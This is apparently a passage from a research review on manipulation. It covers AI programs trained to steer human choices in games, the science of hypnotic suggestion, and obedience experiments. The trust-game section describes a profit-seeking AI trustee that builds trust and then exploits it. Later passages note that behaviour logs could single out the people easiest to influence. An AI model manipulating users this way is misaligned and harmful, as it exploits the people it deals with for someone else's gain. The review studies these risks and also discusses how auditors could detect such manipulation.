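The second game tested self-control. On each of 350 turns, people had to press a key when a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The program controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and did not see how a player responded. Trained on 770 people and tested on 139, it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 with random timing to 11.7. It did so mainly by putting more of the rare symbols late in the game, when people make more errors.

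In the third game, which involved trust, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give any part of them to the program, which acted as trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the program decided how much to return. One version of the program aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It developed this strategy, which confidence tricksters have used for centuries, from only a model of how investors react.

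A second version aimed for equal earnings on both sides and narrowed the gap. When a player invested about 10 units, which became 30, this version returned roughly 30% of them, close to the third that would leave each side with 20. So the same method can steer people towards fairness, and the harm comes from the goal someone sets for it.

### Optimisation against a good rule of thumb

It is unclear how much the model adds to this kind of steering, because a hand-designed rule won a contest to steer choices in nearly the same two-option game. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the contest, whose organisers tested all the entries on 3,521 people. The three researchers designed the winning rule on the theory that people are drawn to regular patterns. It gave out the target's rewards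 at slowly lengthening intervals, broke the pattern whenever the player tried the other option, and resumed it when the player came back.

Players chose its target on 69.8% of turns, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli and colleagues reached with a trained network. The two results come from separate experiments with different players, so they are not a direct comparison. Still, in a game this simple, a strategy based on one good idea about human psychology did about as well as one optimised against a model.

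Being steered cost players about three cents on average. Under the winning rule, those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the rest 24.6, at a cent each, so nobody had much reason to resist. These games show that a program can sway people between options they do not care about. They do not test whether it could push people into choices they oppose, and neither team reported results from after the game.

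### The receiver has to match the model

Dezfouli and colleagues found that a strategy trained to steer one kind of player lost most of its power against another. They had also trained a program against Q-learning, a standard computer method for learning from rewards. It steered Q-learning to the target 73.4% of the time, but the simulated human player only 58.1% of the time. The program trained on people steered Q-learning to the target only 55.2% of the time.

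Players also responded differently to the contest's winning rule, with some choosing the target almost constantly and others hardly leaning towards it. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) classed 36% of people as resistant to reward schedules of this type. These people had started out nearly indifferent between the options. A small model of a person's behaviour before the manipulation predicted fairly well how far it would move them (absolute correlation 0.60). Anyone with records of people's earlier behaviour could therefore identify in advance the people easiest to influence.

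*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated pictures that neural networks could not clearly classify. The researchers expected different people to see different things in these pictures, and fitted models to individuals using a limited number of their answers. If this works well, an attacker could look for the picture that sways a particular viewer, but would first need that viewer's answers.

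In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Veerabadran's co-authors, called targeted manipulation one of his largest personal fears about AI. He said that Twitter could keep him scrolling for two hours just by rearranging existing posts, and that video, sound and text generated live for one person's brain would be more powerful. None of the experiments comes near that, but they don't show how far better models could take such effects.

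Records of behaviour could also help catch manipulation. George and colleagues propose that auditors fit a small model to each user's history and flag people whose responses to missing rewards drift outside the normal range. Auditors would need the detailed logs that companies running feeds, games and shops already hold. A company could use the same logs to build the steering program.

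## What hypnotic suggestion changes, and in whom

Unlike the steering programs, which worked from records of how people had behaved in earlier games, a hypnotist uses ordinary speech and often knows little about the listener. Some listeners still feel an arm lift by itself, or feel less pain when something hurts them. The hypnotist does this with suggestions, which are statements that something is happening or will happen ("your arm is getting heavy"), meant to make the listener experience them as true.

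### A session and its score

Zahedi, Lynn and Sommer (2024), in *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions*, divide a hypnosis session into three phases. The hypnotist begins with an induction, usually instructions to relax and focus, then gives a series of suggestions, and finally ends the session. In laboratories, hypnotists read the suggestions from a standard list so that researchers can compare people.

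One such list, the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, has twelve items. In one, people hold up their hands and "imagine a force attracting your hands toward each other, pulling them together". They pass if their hands move noticeably closer. In another, they lock their fingers together, are told that the fingers are tightly stuck, and try to pull them apart. They pass if the fingers stay locked. A person's hypnotisability score is the number of items they pass, and researchers usually class 0–4 as low, 5–7 as medium and 8–12 as high.

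A volunteer could pass a test of hypnotic suggestion by making the right hand movements on purpose, out of politeness, so the Phenomenological Control Scale relies on people's ratings of what they felt. Phenomenological control is the ability to change one's own experience to fit a suggestion or expectation without noticing that one is doing it. People hear ten suggestions, in a script that never mentions hypnosis, and rate each experience from 0 (nothing) to 5. Imaizumi and Suzuki (2025), in *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, tested 261 people, and Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, tested 299.

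| Suggested experience | What a rating of 5 means | Average, Japanese version | Average, German version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outstretched hand grows heavy | As if holding a heavy object | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| A force pulls the hands together | As strong as real magnets | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| The arm goes stiff | No effort could bend it | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| The hand is too heavy to lift | As if something very heavy pressed on it | 2.4 | 2.5 |
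| A sweet taste, then a sour one | Strong tastes | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| A mosquito is nearby | As if it were really there | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Memory of the session is blocked | A complete blank | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| An urge to press the space bar, with no memory of the instruction | A clear urge and no memory | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Music is playing | As clear as on the best sound system | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Only two of three balls are visible | The third ball is invisible | 0.6 | 0.3 |

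A person's score is the average of the ten items. Suppose someone rates the first seven 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and gives the music and the balls 0. For the space bar, they rate the urge 4 and the forgetting 1. The score for that item is the square root of the two ratings multiplied together, which is 2. Someone who felt the urge but remembered the instruction perfectly would get 0 on that item, because the suggestion was to do both. The ten items add up to 19, so the person's score is 1.9, which is the average for the original English version.

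Scores form a rough bell curve. The Japanese scores ran from 0 to 3.85, so at least one person felt nothing and nobody came close to feeling everything. The hypnotist can choose quite precisely what to suggest, but the table shows that most people respond only to the easier suggestions. Suggesting that an arm feels heavy works fairly well, but suggesting that a visible ball has disappeared hardly ever works.

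Hypnotisability is stable over time. When 152 of the Japanese participants took the test again a month later, their two scores correlated at 0.78. Among people tested at about age 20 and again 25 years later, the correlation was about 0.7, higher than the usual figures for personality or IQ.

The share of people who count as hypnotisable depends on the cutoff researchers use. One estimate is that 85–90% of people fall in the medium or high groups, and another is that two thirds of adults are at least somewhat hypnotisable and 15% are highly hypnotisable.

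### Movement and pain

When a responsive person is told that their arm is floating upwards, the arm rises, and they feel that it is rising by itself. Researchers can film the arm, but they have to rely on the person's report of how it feels. Heap writes in *Hypnosis: The Modern Scientific Perspective* that no serious researcher still doubts these reports.

*Entranced*, Musser's first-hand account from 2026, describes the low end of the range. Zoltan Dienes, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, asked him to imagine a magnetic force between his hands, and they drifted together a little, apparently on their own. Almost none of the later suggestions worked. Musser could not hear a buzzing fly or feel a helium balloon tugging at his hand, and Dienes placed him in the fifth percentile of people the team had surveyed.

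The best measurements concern pain. *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief* (Thompson, Terhune and colleagues, 2019) combined 85 experiments on 3,632 healthy volunteers, who felt heat, cold, pressure or electric shocks with and without hypnosis. Without hypnosis they rated the pain at about 5.5 out of 10. Hypnosis that included a direct suggestion of relief, for example that a glove was protecting the hand, lowered the rating by 2.3 points (42%) in highly hypnotisable people. The reduction was 1.6 points (29%) in the medium group and about 1 point (17%) in the low group. When hypnotists left out the suggestion of relief, the reductions shrank to 25%, 12% and almost nothing.

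These ratings are self-reported, and volunteers may lower them because of cues that reveal what the experimenter hopes for, called demand characteristics. Hypnosis also let people endure a painful stimulus for longer or at a higher intensity. This is a measure of behaviour, but someone eager to please can hold out longer too. Brain scans add some support, since suggestions of pain relief change activity in regions involved in pain. Most of the experiments compared hypnosis with no treatment, so it is unclear how much of the relief came from attention and expectation.

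Hypnosis reduces pain less in patients than in laboratory experiments. *A Systematic Review of Hypnosis for Clinical Pain Relief* (Yim and Derbyshire, 2026) pooled 57 trials with 4,572 participants who had pain from surgery, burns, headaches and other causes. Compared with waiting lists, usual care and similar controls, hypnosis reduced pain by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), while the laboratory figure was 0.74. Part of this gap probably comes from who took part, because many laboratory experiments tested highly hypnotisable people separately, while the review left out trials that had picked patients for their responsiveness. Hypnosis did not do better than relaxation, education about pain or cognitive behavioural therapy.

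Hypnotisability also predicts less in a clinic than in a laboratory. Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response*, cite an earlier pooled correlation of 0.24 between hypnotisability and patients' outcomes after hypnosis, which means hypnotisability accounts for about 6% of the variation in outcomes. They found no link in their own trial of 94 people with mild to moderate depression, but the trial was too small to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

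### Colours and words

A typical suggestion about colour is that a grey picture is in colour. Dienes told Musser that he had suggested to a very responsive woman looking at a green bottle that she could turn it red. She began to say that she couldn't, then exclaimed that it had turned red. This is only her report, and nobody measured what her visual system was doing.

The Stroop task provides a firmer test. People name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. When the word "red" is printed in blue, they take longer to answer "blue" because they cannot help reading the word. Psychologists time this delay, called interference, so people cannot shorten it just by claiming that the words look strange. They might shorten it with a trick such as letting their eyes go out of focus.

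In 2002 Amir Raz and colleagues reported that a hypnotic suggestion could abolish Stroop interference by making people experience the words as meaningless. In 2006 Raz, working with Irving Kirsch and others, got the same effect without an induction, provided the participants were hypnotisable. Several researchers had earlier tried suggesting colour blindness, which should also have removed the conflict between word and ink colour, but it did not work. So a suggestion that changes what people say about colour may leave their processing of colour intact. The American psychologist John Kihlstrom discussed the main findings in an interview with Cosmic Pancakes.

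A 2021 experiment at the University of Sussex compared a suggestion that the words would be meaningless symbols with an instruction to imagine them as gibberish. They reduced the interference by similar amounts, and both worked better than telling people to try their best. The main difference was that the suggestion felt involuntary and the imagining felt deliberate. The researchers tested only highly responsive people, so the result doesn't show that people in general could do this by imagining.

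Zahedi and colleagues cite brain and pupil recordings from related experiments, which indicate that people rely heavily on mental control they prepare in advance. This suggests they are concentrating unusually well rather than losing the ability to read. Hypnosis without a suggestion about the words may instead increase Stroop interference, according to research cited in *Automatic minds* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2025). What people hear during the session therefore matters more than being hypnotised.

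### Signs that people are not just pretending

The psychologist Martin Orne compared people responsive to hypnosis with simulators, people he told to fake it. He suggested to both groups that they would not be aware of a chair in front of them, then asked them to walk forward. Some responsive people who reported seeing no chair still walked around it. Simulators were more likely to bump into it, presumably because they thought a hypnotised person would.

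Suggestion can also change what people say they hear or see while the sound or sight still affects them. Hearing your own voice through headphones with a slight delay makes it hard to speak normally. Heap describes responsive people who said, after a suggestion, that they could not hear themselves, but the delay still disrupted their speech. Others said they could not see a list of oddly spelled words, but those spellings still influenced their answers in a later spelling test.

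Similarly, people who cannot recall a list of words after a suggestion of amnesia are still influenced by those words when they complete word fragments or give word associations. Kihlstrom notes that deliberately trying not to think of something tends to bring it back more strongly afterwards, while suggested amnesia has no such rebound.

Together, these results make it unlikely that everyone is faking. They also mean that suggestion changes the person's awareness of the chair, the voice and the words, while the eyes, the ears and much of the brain go on processing them. Heap adds that critics have questioned Orne's methods and that not every responsive person behaves this way.

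### What the induction adds

Hypnotists have always put great effort into opening a session. In eighteenth-century Vienna, Franz Mesmer used a penetrating gaze, the laying-on of hands and iron rods, and his patients tended to have convulsions. Later patients fell into a kind of sleep instead. This change suggests people did what they expected hypnosis to make them do.

A hypnotic induction adds little to people's response to suggestion. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, put the gain at around 10% over the same suggestions without an induction, and it seems to come from the word "hypnosis". Heap cites an experiment by Kirsch and Wayne Braffman in which 46% of people responded more after an induction, 29% responded the same and 25% responded less. People also respond about as well if they pedal an exercise bicycle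 while hearing that they are growing more alert, swallow a pill stamped "hypnosis", or breathe ordinary air that an experimenter has described as a powerful gas.

Kihlstrom thinks that this understates the induction's effect. He recalculated the results of experiments that Clark Hull published in 1933 and found an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists count as large. A 1961 experiment with a wider range of suggestions gave the same figure. The two views differ less than they seem to. A modest gain can look large when it is divided by the spread of scores. People who go through a full induction also know that it is hypnosis, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of calling it hypnosis.

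Schiltenwolf and colleagues report that average scores on the Phenomenological Control Scale are higher than on the hypnosis scale it came from, mainly because fewer people score very low. They think the word "hypnosis" makes some people hold back because they see responding as a sign of weakness. The newer scale presents responding as a skill.

If suggestion doesn't need an induction, it may affect people in situations that nobody calls hypnosis. Lush and colleagues tested this with the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter hides a participant's hand and brushes it in time with a visible fake one. Many people start to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Among 353 participants, more hypnotisable people tended to report a stronger illusion, with a correlation of 0.26. Hypnotisability also predicted who felt pain or touch while watching it happen to someone else.

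Lush and colleagues suggest that participants in the rubber hand illusion work out what they are supposed to feel and then, without realising it, produce the feeling. If they are right, a person can respond to a suggestion that nobody has spoken. They tried to test this by telling some participants to expect the illusion when the brushing was out of time, but this did not change people's expectations as planned. The evidence is therefore only a fairly weak correlation.

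### Competing explanations

Researchers agree on most of these findings and disagree about what causes them.

In the traditional view, an induction puts people into a trance, an altered state of consciousness in which suggestions take hold. Inductions have only weak effects, which counts against this view. Kihlstrom defends a milder version, in which anyone who really stops feeling pain or really cannot remember is in an altered state by definition, however they got there. Heap allows that a minority may experience something like a trance. These people come round confused, or believe that a 45-minute session lasted five minutes.

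Dissociation theories hold that parts of the mind that normally work together stop doing so. Ernest Hilgard, who developed the best-known version in the 1970s, compared this to driving a car while absorbed in conversation. In his account, a person whose arm rises is aware of the movement but no longer of the effort of lifting it. This fits the behaviour of the people who walked round the chair they could not see.

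Other psychologists explain hypnosis through ordinary social life. Kirsch argues that expecting a response directly produces it. Theodore Sarbin treated hypnosis as a role that people play, sometimes so absorbed in it that they forget they are playing. These theories explain why pills and exercise bicycles work as well as a soothing voice. They have more trouble explaining why people who respond strongly still do so 25 years later, while others who may want to respond just as much cannot.

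Dienes and Josef Perner's cold control theory underlies the idea of phenomenological control. According to the theory, a person who hears that their arm is rising intentionally lifts it but mistakenly believes that they did not intend to. Kihlstrom regards the theory as a variant of dissociation, and thinks the Sussex experiment on imagining gibberish fits both accounts.

Prediction-based accounts assume that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report, compares the prediction with the incoming signals, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. Zahedi and colleagues propose that a person who is told their arm is heavy mentally simulates the heaviness. In their account, the brain then gives less weight to signals from the arm that contradict the simulation, so the arm feels heavy. The theory covers movement, pain and perception with one mechanism, but Imaizumi and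 Suzuki note that other researchers have criticised such accounts as inadequate.

In most of these theories, the hypnotised person takes an active part. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the participant is willing and cooperative, and the researchers Musser interviewed described hypnosis as something people do to themselves with a guide. If so, hypnosis would be a poor way to overpower somebody, although experimenters have had to test separately whether hypnotised people will do things they would otherwise refuse.

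### Attempts to make people more responsive

If dissociation or cold control is right, weakening the brain regions that monitor a person's own intentions should make that person more hypnotisable. Researchers have tried this on the left side of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps plan and control behaviour. *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion* describes a test in which Dienes and Sam Hutton gave moderately responsive people five minutes of magnetic pulses through the skull. Participants' responses to suggestion were 6% higher than with pulses to another spot. A later attempt to repeat this found that pulses on the left side had no effect. Pulses on the right side changed what people did but not what they reported feeling.

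The largest of these trials, run at Stanford University and published in 2024, included 80 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, and excluded anyone who was already highly hypnotisable. The researchers used brain scans to choose a target in each person's brain, then applied either 92 seconds of magnetic pulses or a sham treatment. Hypnotisability scores, on a ten-point scale, rose more after the real pulses than after the sham, but the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046). An hour later the groups no longer differed. Only two people in each group gained more than three points.

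Perri and Di Filippo (2022), in *Alteration of hypnotic experience following transcranial electrical stimulation*, reported a 15.4% rise in responsiveness with a weak electric current in a study of 33 people. Alcohol also raises responsiveness slightly, according to a controlled experiment that Dienes described to Musser. Training programmes have given inconsistent results. Nobody has found a dependable way to make a person like Musser as responsive as the woman with the bottle, and the methods that have shown some effect use a magnet, an electric current or alcohol rather than words or images.

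Brain stimulation experiments also give some evidence against the theory that hypnosis works purely through expectation. Pulses to the prefrontal cortex completely blocked the pain relief people get from a placebo, a dummy treatment they expect to work. If the theory were right, the same pulses should weaken hypnosis too, but in experiments on the left side they strengthened it or made no difference. These were separate experiments with different doses, so the comparison doesn't rule the theory out.

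### Hypnosis from a recording or an app

Hypnotic suggestions can work without a human hypnotist in the room. Imaizumi and Suzuki gave suggestions online in a computer-generated voice and got average scores close to those from the original scale, which researchers had given in person. Thompson and colleagues found no difference in pain relief between live and recorded hypnosis. In the 2026 trial *Promoting relaxation through essential oil-enhanced digital hypnotherapy*, an automated website ran the sessions and emailed participants an invitation every 48 hours for four weeks.

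Apps already sell this kind of hypnosis. *User Outcomes for an App-Delivered Hypnosis Intervention for Menopausal Hot Flashes* (Scheffrahn, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from users of Evia, an app that plays recorded sessions. Hot flashes are sudden waves of heat that many women have around the menopause. They come and go, and people tend to look for treatment when their symptoms are worst, so users may improve whether or not the recordings help.

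In *Self-Administered Hypnosis vs Sham Hypnosis for Hot Flashes*, Elkins, Arring and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 postmenopausal women to two groups. One group listened every day for six weeks to 20-minute recordings with a hypnotic induction and images of coolness. The other listened to white noise labelled "hypnosis". The women recorded their hot flashes in diaries, and the researchers combined frequency and severity into one score.

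After six weeks the combined score had fallen by 53.4% with the real recordings and 40.9% with white noise, and after twelve weeks by 60.9% and 44.2%. The main test for a difference between the groups over time narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), and about a quarter of the women had no score at twelve weeks. The recordings probably helped, but women who heard only noise improved about three-quarters as much. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of their improvement came from the label and how much would have happened anyway. It also can't show whether the effect lasts once people stop, because women in the hypnosis group were still practising about eight times a week at the end.

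Riva and colleagues argue that a hypnotised person resembles a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Both respond fluently with little checking of their own output, depend heavily on what they have just been told, and can state falsehoods with confidence. Their review compares earlier findings from the two fields and includes no new experiment. In this comparison, the model corresponds to the hypnotised person and the user who writes the prompt to the hypnotist, so even an exact likeness would not be evidence about whether a chatbot could hypnotise or manipulate its users.

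## Whether hypnosis can make people act against their will

In the experiments described so far, hypnotists mostly asked volunteers to do things they had no reason to refuse, such as feeling an arm become light or feeling less pain. To show that hypnosis can override someone's will, researchers must get a person to do something they would otherwise refuse, and rule out the setting and the hypnotist's authority as the reason the person obeyed.

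Doctors argued about whether hypnosis could make people act against their will long before anyone tested it carefully. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial behavior and hypnosis*, traces the dispute to 1784, when a French commission judged Mesmer's kind of treatment dangerous to morality. In the 1880s doctors in Nancy held that a hypnotised person was an automaton who would follow any suggestion. Their rivals at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris reported that even deeply hypnotised patients refused suggestions they disliked.

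Others worried that a hypnotist could disguise a crime from the person committing it. The 1898 editorial *Hypnotism and Crime* quotes a Dr Mercier, who pointed out that travelling showmen got people to eat a tallow candle by telling them it was celery. He asked why a butcher would not cut a child's throat if a hypnotist suggested that the child was a sheep.

Both sides had made their claims impossible to refute. If a hypnotised person refused to commit a crime, believers in the hypnotist's power could say the hypnosis had not been deep enough, and if the person obeyed, sceptics could say the person had secretly wanted to.

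### Snakes and acid

In 1939 the American psychologist L. W. Rowland asked deeply hypnotised people to reach into a box and pick up a live rattlesnake. He told two of them that it was a coil of rope. One reached for it and hit a pane of invisible glass, and the other came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two more reached for the snake although Rowland had not disguised what it was. Another two threw concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant's face when Rowland told them to. For comparison, Rowland asked 42 other people to pick up the snake. All but one were frightened and would not go near the box.

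P. C. Young reported similar results in 1952. Seven of his eight hypnotised participants handled snakes and threw nitric acid, but recoiled from these tasks when awake. Rowland and Young had pressed hypnotised people hard to obey and had not pressed people who were awake in the same way, so the results are weaker evidence for hypnotic control than they seem.

Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated Young's procedure as exactly as they could at the University of Sydney and added the comparisons it had lacked. Participants began by taking four harmless things out of a box: a coin, a piece of chalk, a lizard and a snake. Three tasks that looked dangerous followed.

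1. An assistant in thick gloves put a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, into the box. The hypnotist told the participant to pick it up and put it in a bag. By then a sheet of glass covered the opening, so a hand that reached for the snake hit the glass. The glass was so hard to see that several curious members of the department bruised their knuckles on it.
2. The participant watched a halfpenny dissolve in fuming nitric acid for about a minute, and then had to take it out with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. The acid was real.
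3. While the hypnotist washed the participant's hand, the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. The hypnotist then told the participant to feel furious with the assistant and throw the acid in his face. The assistant was Evans, who had recruited the participants.

Six participants were highly responsive to hypnosis. Another six, the simulators, had not responded in at least two long sessions, and Evans told them to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotised. Orne, the hypnotist, did not know who was simulating, so he couldn't treat the two groups differently, even by accident. If the simulators obeyed too, the situation alone was enough to produce obedience. Eighteen more people took part without hypnosis or pretence. In the results below, an attempt counts as doing the task.

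| Group (six people in each) | How the experimenter treated them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | Pressed them and expected them to obey | Five did all three tasks; the harmless lizard upset the sixth too much to continue |
| Simulators | Exactly as above | All six did all three tasks |
| Awake, told they were an ordinary comparison group | As similarly as possible, expecting them to obey | Five did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused to handle the snake |
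| Awake, treated like Rowland's 42 visitors | Asked if they were willing and let them see that he expected a refusal | Three reached for the snake; only one did the acid tasks |
| Awake, without the harmless tasks first | Inconsistently, because the experimenters had confused two aims | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid; a third tried to take out the coin |

The next day Orne asked the five hypnotised people who had obeyed whether they would do the tasks while awake. Two agreed to reach for the snake and throw the acid, and a third took out the coin, but generally they refused. The six simulators had done everything without ever being hypnotised, so these refusals do not prove that hypnosis had made the five obey the day before, as Young would have concluded.

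In interviews after the experiment, almost everyone who had obeyed said they had felt safe because they assumed that responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. They thought that someone had removed the snake's venom or fangs, that the acid was fake, or that Evans would duck in time. One suspected that Evans was an illusion made with mirrors. When the researchers informally asked university staff to do the same things, all of them refused every task, even taking out the coin. They weren't taking part in an experiment, so they had no reason to assume that someone was looking after them.

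The Sydney experiment undermines Rowland's and Young's evidence, but it does not show that hypnosis adds nothing. All six simulators did all the tasks, so the hypnotised group could not have done more. The hypnotised people also said they had felt more passive and less concerned about the consequences during the experiment than they did the next day. Evans judged them less hesitant than the simulators in reaching for the snake, but he knew who was hypnotised.

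Orne and Evans wrote that their study could not establish whether hypnosis can produce antisocial acts. They doubted that any laboratory experiment could settle the question, because volunteers seem to assume that anything a scientist firmly asks them to do is safe.

### Obedience without hypnosis

Orne introduced the term demand characteristics for the cues from which participants infer what an experimenter expects, and the acid tasks show how strong these cues can be. Participants who were awake mostly carried out the tasks when the experimenter seemed to expect them to and mostly refused when he seemed to expect a refusal, although he described the danger to both groups.

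Orne asked acquaintances to do him a favour and, once they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They usually asked why. When he asked other acquaintances to take part in an experiment and then told them to do five push-ups, they usually asked where they should do them. He also gave volunteers stacks of random numbers to add up, and told them to tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces. He had hoped to find a task so pointless that people would refuse it, but they kept going until the experimenters gave up.

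Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, the best known on obedience, got far more obedience than psychiatrists had predicted, without using hypnosis. A volunteer had to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, moving one switch higher each time. The other person was an accomplice who received no shocks but screamed and begged the volunteer to stop. Forty psychiatrists guessed that about one volunteer in a thousand would go to the top of the scale. *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* (Orne, 1972) gives the actual figure as 30% to 66%. Orne thought that an experimenter who gives such an order also conveys that it is safe to obey. If he was right, the results are weaker evidence than people have usually thought that ordinary people will hurt a stranger on command.

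### Harm that no precaution can undo

Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried tasks that were objectionable rather than dangerous. *Hypnosis and Will* (Heap, 2025) lists slandering people, stealing, dealing in heroin, mutilating a Bible and cutting up the national flag. Some of these are better tests than the snake, because a person cutting up a flag can't assume that a hidden sheet of glass will prevent the damage. Many hypnotised people obeyed, but simulators were equally likely to. Heap doesn't think these were very good experiments, partly because of the ethical difficulties.

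The strongest single case is an experiment Milton Kline published in 1958. A lawyer who had volunteered for research on the legal implications of hypnosis exposed himself under hypnosis in what appeared to be a public place. The police had helped to keep the public away, presumably without his knowledge. One of Kline's five hypnotists failed to get him to do it and dropped out. Only one of the other four succeeded by telling him directly, and that hypnotist already had a relationship with him.

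The lawyer risked his career, so he seems to have acted out of more than politeness. But he was only one man, and nobody tried to persuade him without hypnosis. He was also interested in the question the researchers were studying, which may have made him unusually willing. The lawyer was not especially upset when Kline lifted his amnesia about six months later.

Orne designed an experiment that would avoid these problems. A graduate student would hypnotise participants several times in a laboratory, then invite each one to his home, hypnotise them again and tell them to steal the examination he needed to pass for his doctorate. Because the student would obviously gain from the theft, participants would be less likely to think it was part of the research. If the simulators refused or reported him while some hypnotised people stole the paper, hypnosis would have caused a real crime. Orne thought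 that the ethical limits on research made a rigorous test unlikely.

### Whether hypnotised people can refuse

In the 1920s Young asked people to pick one suggestion from a list before he hypnotised them, then try to resist it under hypnosis. They succeeded, even in deep hypnosis. W. R. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and found the opposite, and in 1951 J. G. Watkins described a woman who could not resist suggestions even when he offered her money to do so. Orne thought the results differed because each hypnotist had unintentionally conveyed what he expected to happen. If so, none of the three results reliably shows whether hypnotised people can resist suggestions.

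Refusals that surprise the hypnotist are more informative. The British doctor Milne Bramwell described a woman who would not uncover her chest under hypnosis, although she had often done so when he examined her awake. Another woman refused to make a fist under hypnosis but made one without hesitating when awake. She turned out to have often been punished for fighting as a child.

The French psychologist Pierre Janet described a hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière who, in a demonstration for judges and magistrates, stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar on command. After the visitors left, some students suggested to her that she was alone and should undress, and she woke up at once.

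These are only anecdotes, but they are a problem for Mercier's argument about the butcher. Janet's patient evidently knew the difference between a pretend murder and a real embarrassment. The people who walked around a chair they said they could not see also kept track of their surroundings. Disguising the act didn't help Rowland much. He told two people that the snake was a rope, and one of them woke up. Someone who ate a candle on stage may have known that it was a candle and that eating it would do no harm.

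### Instructions that take effect later

A posthypnotic suggestion is an instruction given during hypnosis for the person to carry out afterwards. In fiction, such suggestions turn people into sleeper agents. Researchers have asked how long they last and whether they work when no hypnotist is watching.

In 1964, Esther Damaser studied for her doctoral thesis whether people keep carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion outside the hypnotic setting. *Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond the hypnotic context* (Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2010) later reported the results. She gave 29 students with medium or high hypnotisability 150 addressed postcards each, to post one a day. Some received this instruction as a posthypnotic suggestion, some as an ordinary request after they had woken up, and some as both. On day 69 the head of the project wrote to tell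 them to stop.

People who got the request, with or without the suggestion, sent 44 cards on average, while those who got only the suggestion sent 20.5. The difference was clear among people with medium hypnotisability, but not among the highly hypnotisable, whose results varied widely. Highly hypnotisable people who got only the suggestion kept posting cards for anywhere from 4 to 60 days.

Part of the reason may be that Damaser had told the highly hypnotisable people to forget the session, so they had to guess what she wanted. One remembered the task as lasting a week and couldn't understand why she had so many cards. Another thought Damaser had told him under hypnosis to stop. Interviews also suggested that people given the suggestion understood the task differently from those given the request. The first group posted cards for as long as they felt an urge to, while the second felt they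 should go on for as long as they could.

Each group had only a handful of people, so the twofold difference might have been chance. But Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting*, also found in a 16-week study that a request produced more cards than a suggestion. In their second experiment, hypnotised people sent more cards than simulators given the same suggestion, but no more than people who had simply been asked. Many simulators said they had forgotten or couldn't be bothered. The numbers are harder to interpret because some participants discussed the task with relatives or friends, who helped them or talked them out of it.

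A posthypnotic suggestion can affect what people do for weeks, and many of them experience it as an urge rather than a decision. But a polite request works at least as well. Most volunteers are also happy to post a card, so these studies can't show whether a suggestion would last if the person objected to it.

### When nobody seems to be watching

In 1954 Seymour Fisher told 13 hypnotised people to scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". They did so when he tested them after hypnosis. Then a colleague came in and the conversation turned informal, as though the experiment were over, and nine of them stopped responding to the word. Seven of the nine started again when Fisher hinted that the experiment was continuing.

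Fisher concluded that people carry out a posthypnotic suggestion only when they think the hypnotist expects it. But he had not said how long the suggestion should last, so his subjects may have reasonably assumed it ended with the experiment. In *Occurrence of posthypnotic behavior outside the experimental setting*, Orne, Sheehan and Evans (1968) therefore set a period of 48 hours. They told 17 highly hypnotisable people that during this time their hand would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment", and compared them with 14 people who were pretending to be hypnotised.

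The real test took place in the waiting room, where the receptionist used the word in passing when she paid people and when they arrived the next day. Five of the 17 hypnotised people touched their foreheads on both days, and none of the simulators did. Three simulators responded on the first day only, two of them because they thought someone might be watching. Sheehan and Orne (1968) report in *Some comments on the nature of posthypnotic behavior* that when the hypnotist used the word casually in the corridor, 92% of the simulators responded, against 59% of the hypnotised people.

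This is good evidence that those five people were not just trying to please the hypnotist, because the people who were trying hardest to please him behaved differently. But the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (P = 0.043), and the receptionist knew which group some participants were in, so she may have given them cues.

In 1987, Nicholas Spanos and colleagues tested whether a posthypnotic suggestion works outside the experiment by having students who seemed to have no connection with the study say the cue word. Damaser and colleagues report that there was almost no response, although many people still responded up to a week later when the hypnotist was there. Spanos concluded that people act out a posthypnotic suggestion to achieve a goal, such as being a good participant. Damaser and colleagues point out that hypnotised people still rated their responses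 as more involuntary than people pretending to be hypnotised did, even after the researchers had urged everyone to be honest. That supports the view that the feeling of compulsion is real, but it doesn't show that the suggestion works outside the experiment.

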